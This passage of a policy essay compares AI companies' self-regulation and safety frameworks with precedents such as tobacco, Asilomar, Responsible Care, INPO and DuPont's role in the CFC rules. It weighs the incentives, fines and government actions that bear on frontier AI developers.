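The tobacco industry is a poor comparison for AI companies' warnings about extinction. Cigarette companies denied a danger that their own chemists had recognised, whereas AI executives openly warn of the worst danger anyone attributes to AI. The executives' private statements also tend to agree with their public ones, as Altman's 2015 email does. The comparison works better for harm to users. AI companies hold most of the records that could show such harm, and honest research on another subject could draw attention away from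 it, as research on other causes of cancer did for tobacco. Unlike that research, though, alignment research at least concerns the companies' own products. The tobacco documents became public through whistleblowers and litigation, and the lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually show whether it knew more about the risks to its users than it said.

Asilomar resembles the open letters about AI in who spoke and what they left out. Boyer's position in 1974 was a little like Musk's in 2023, since both signed a call for a pause and then competed in the field. But the biologists did pause. They had no products on sale and few commercial competitors, and most of them depended on public money. In his 2008 article, Berg advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Corporate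 scientists already dominated frontier AI when the 2023 pause letter appeared.

The companies' safety frameworks have some of the same faults as Responsible Care. Each company writes its own, decides whether it has complied, and can change the terms. The September 2026 agreement with President Trump has the same problem. The frameworks are more specific than the chemical industry's codes because they name capabilities that should delay a release. They could still hide poor safety practices if every developer publishes one and outsiders can't tell which companies follow theirs. Giving independent evaluators access would help if they can publish their findings and somebody can act on them.

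INPO is the most attractive model for AI companies because there are only a few frontier developers, and a disaster at one would damage them all. Amodei came close to Rees's argument when he wrote that every company should treat the Hugging Face attack as its own. But INPO is perhaps the hardest model to copy, because AI companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors, while electricity companies did not lose customers when another utility's reactor ran better. Insurance is also unlikely to discipline AI companies as it did utilities, if Anthropic is right that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a bad enough accident.

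The threat of government punishment behind self-policing is also weaker for AI companies. California and New York can fine developers, but the maximum for a first violation is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The European Union's AI Act goes further. From August 2026, it was due to let the European Commission impose much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models and restrict the sale of a dangerous model. The American government acted more forcefully against Anthropic in June 2026, but it did so by a sudden order, and companies have less reason to inspect one another if they can't predict what the government will punish.

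DuPont is the most hopeful comparison because it shows that a leading company's self-interest can help pass an effective rule. Anthropic might play that part if strict testing made customers willing to pay more for a carefully tested model. If the rule also raised rivals' costs, a government could tax the extra profits, as with CFCs. But scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer while there was still time to stop it, and nobody has a comparable measurement for the risk of losing control of AI. DuPont could also sell a different chemical for the same refrigerator, while AI companies have no substitute for the capabilities they warn about, which are the ones their customers pay for.
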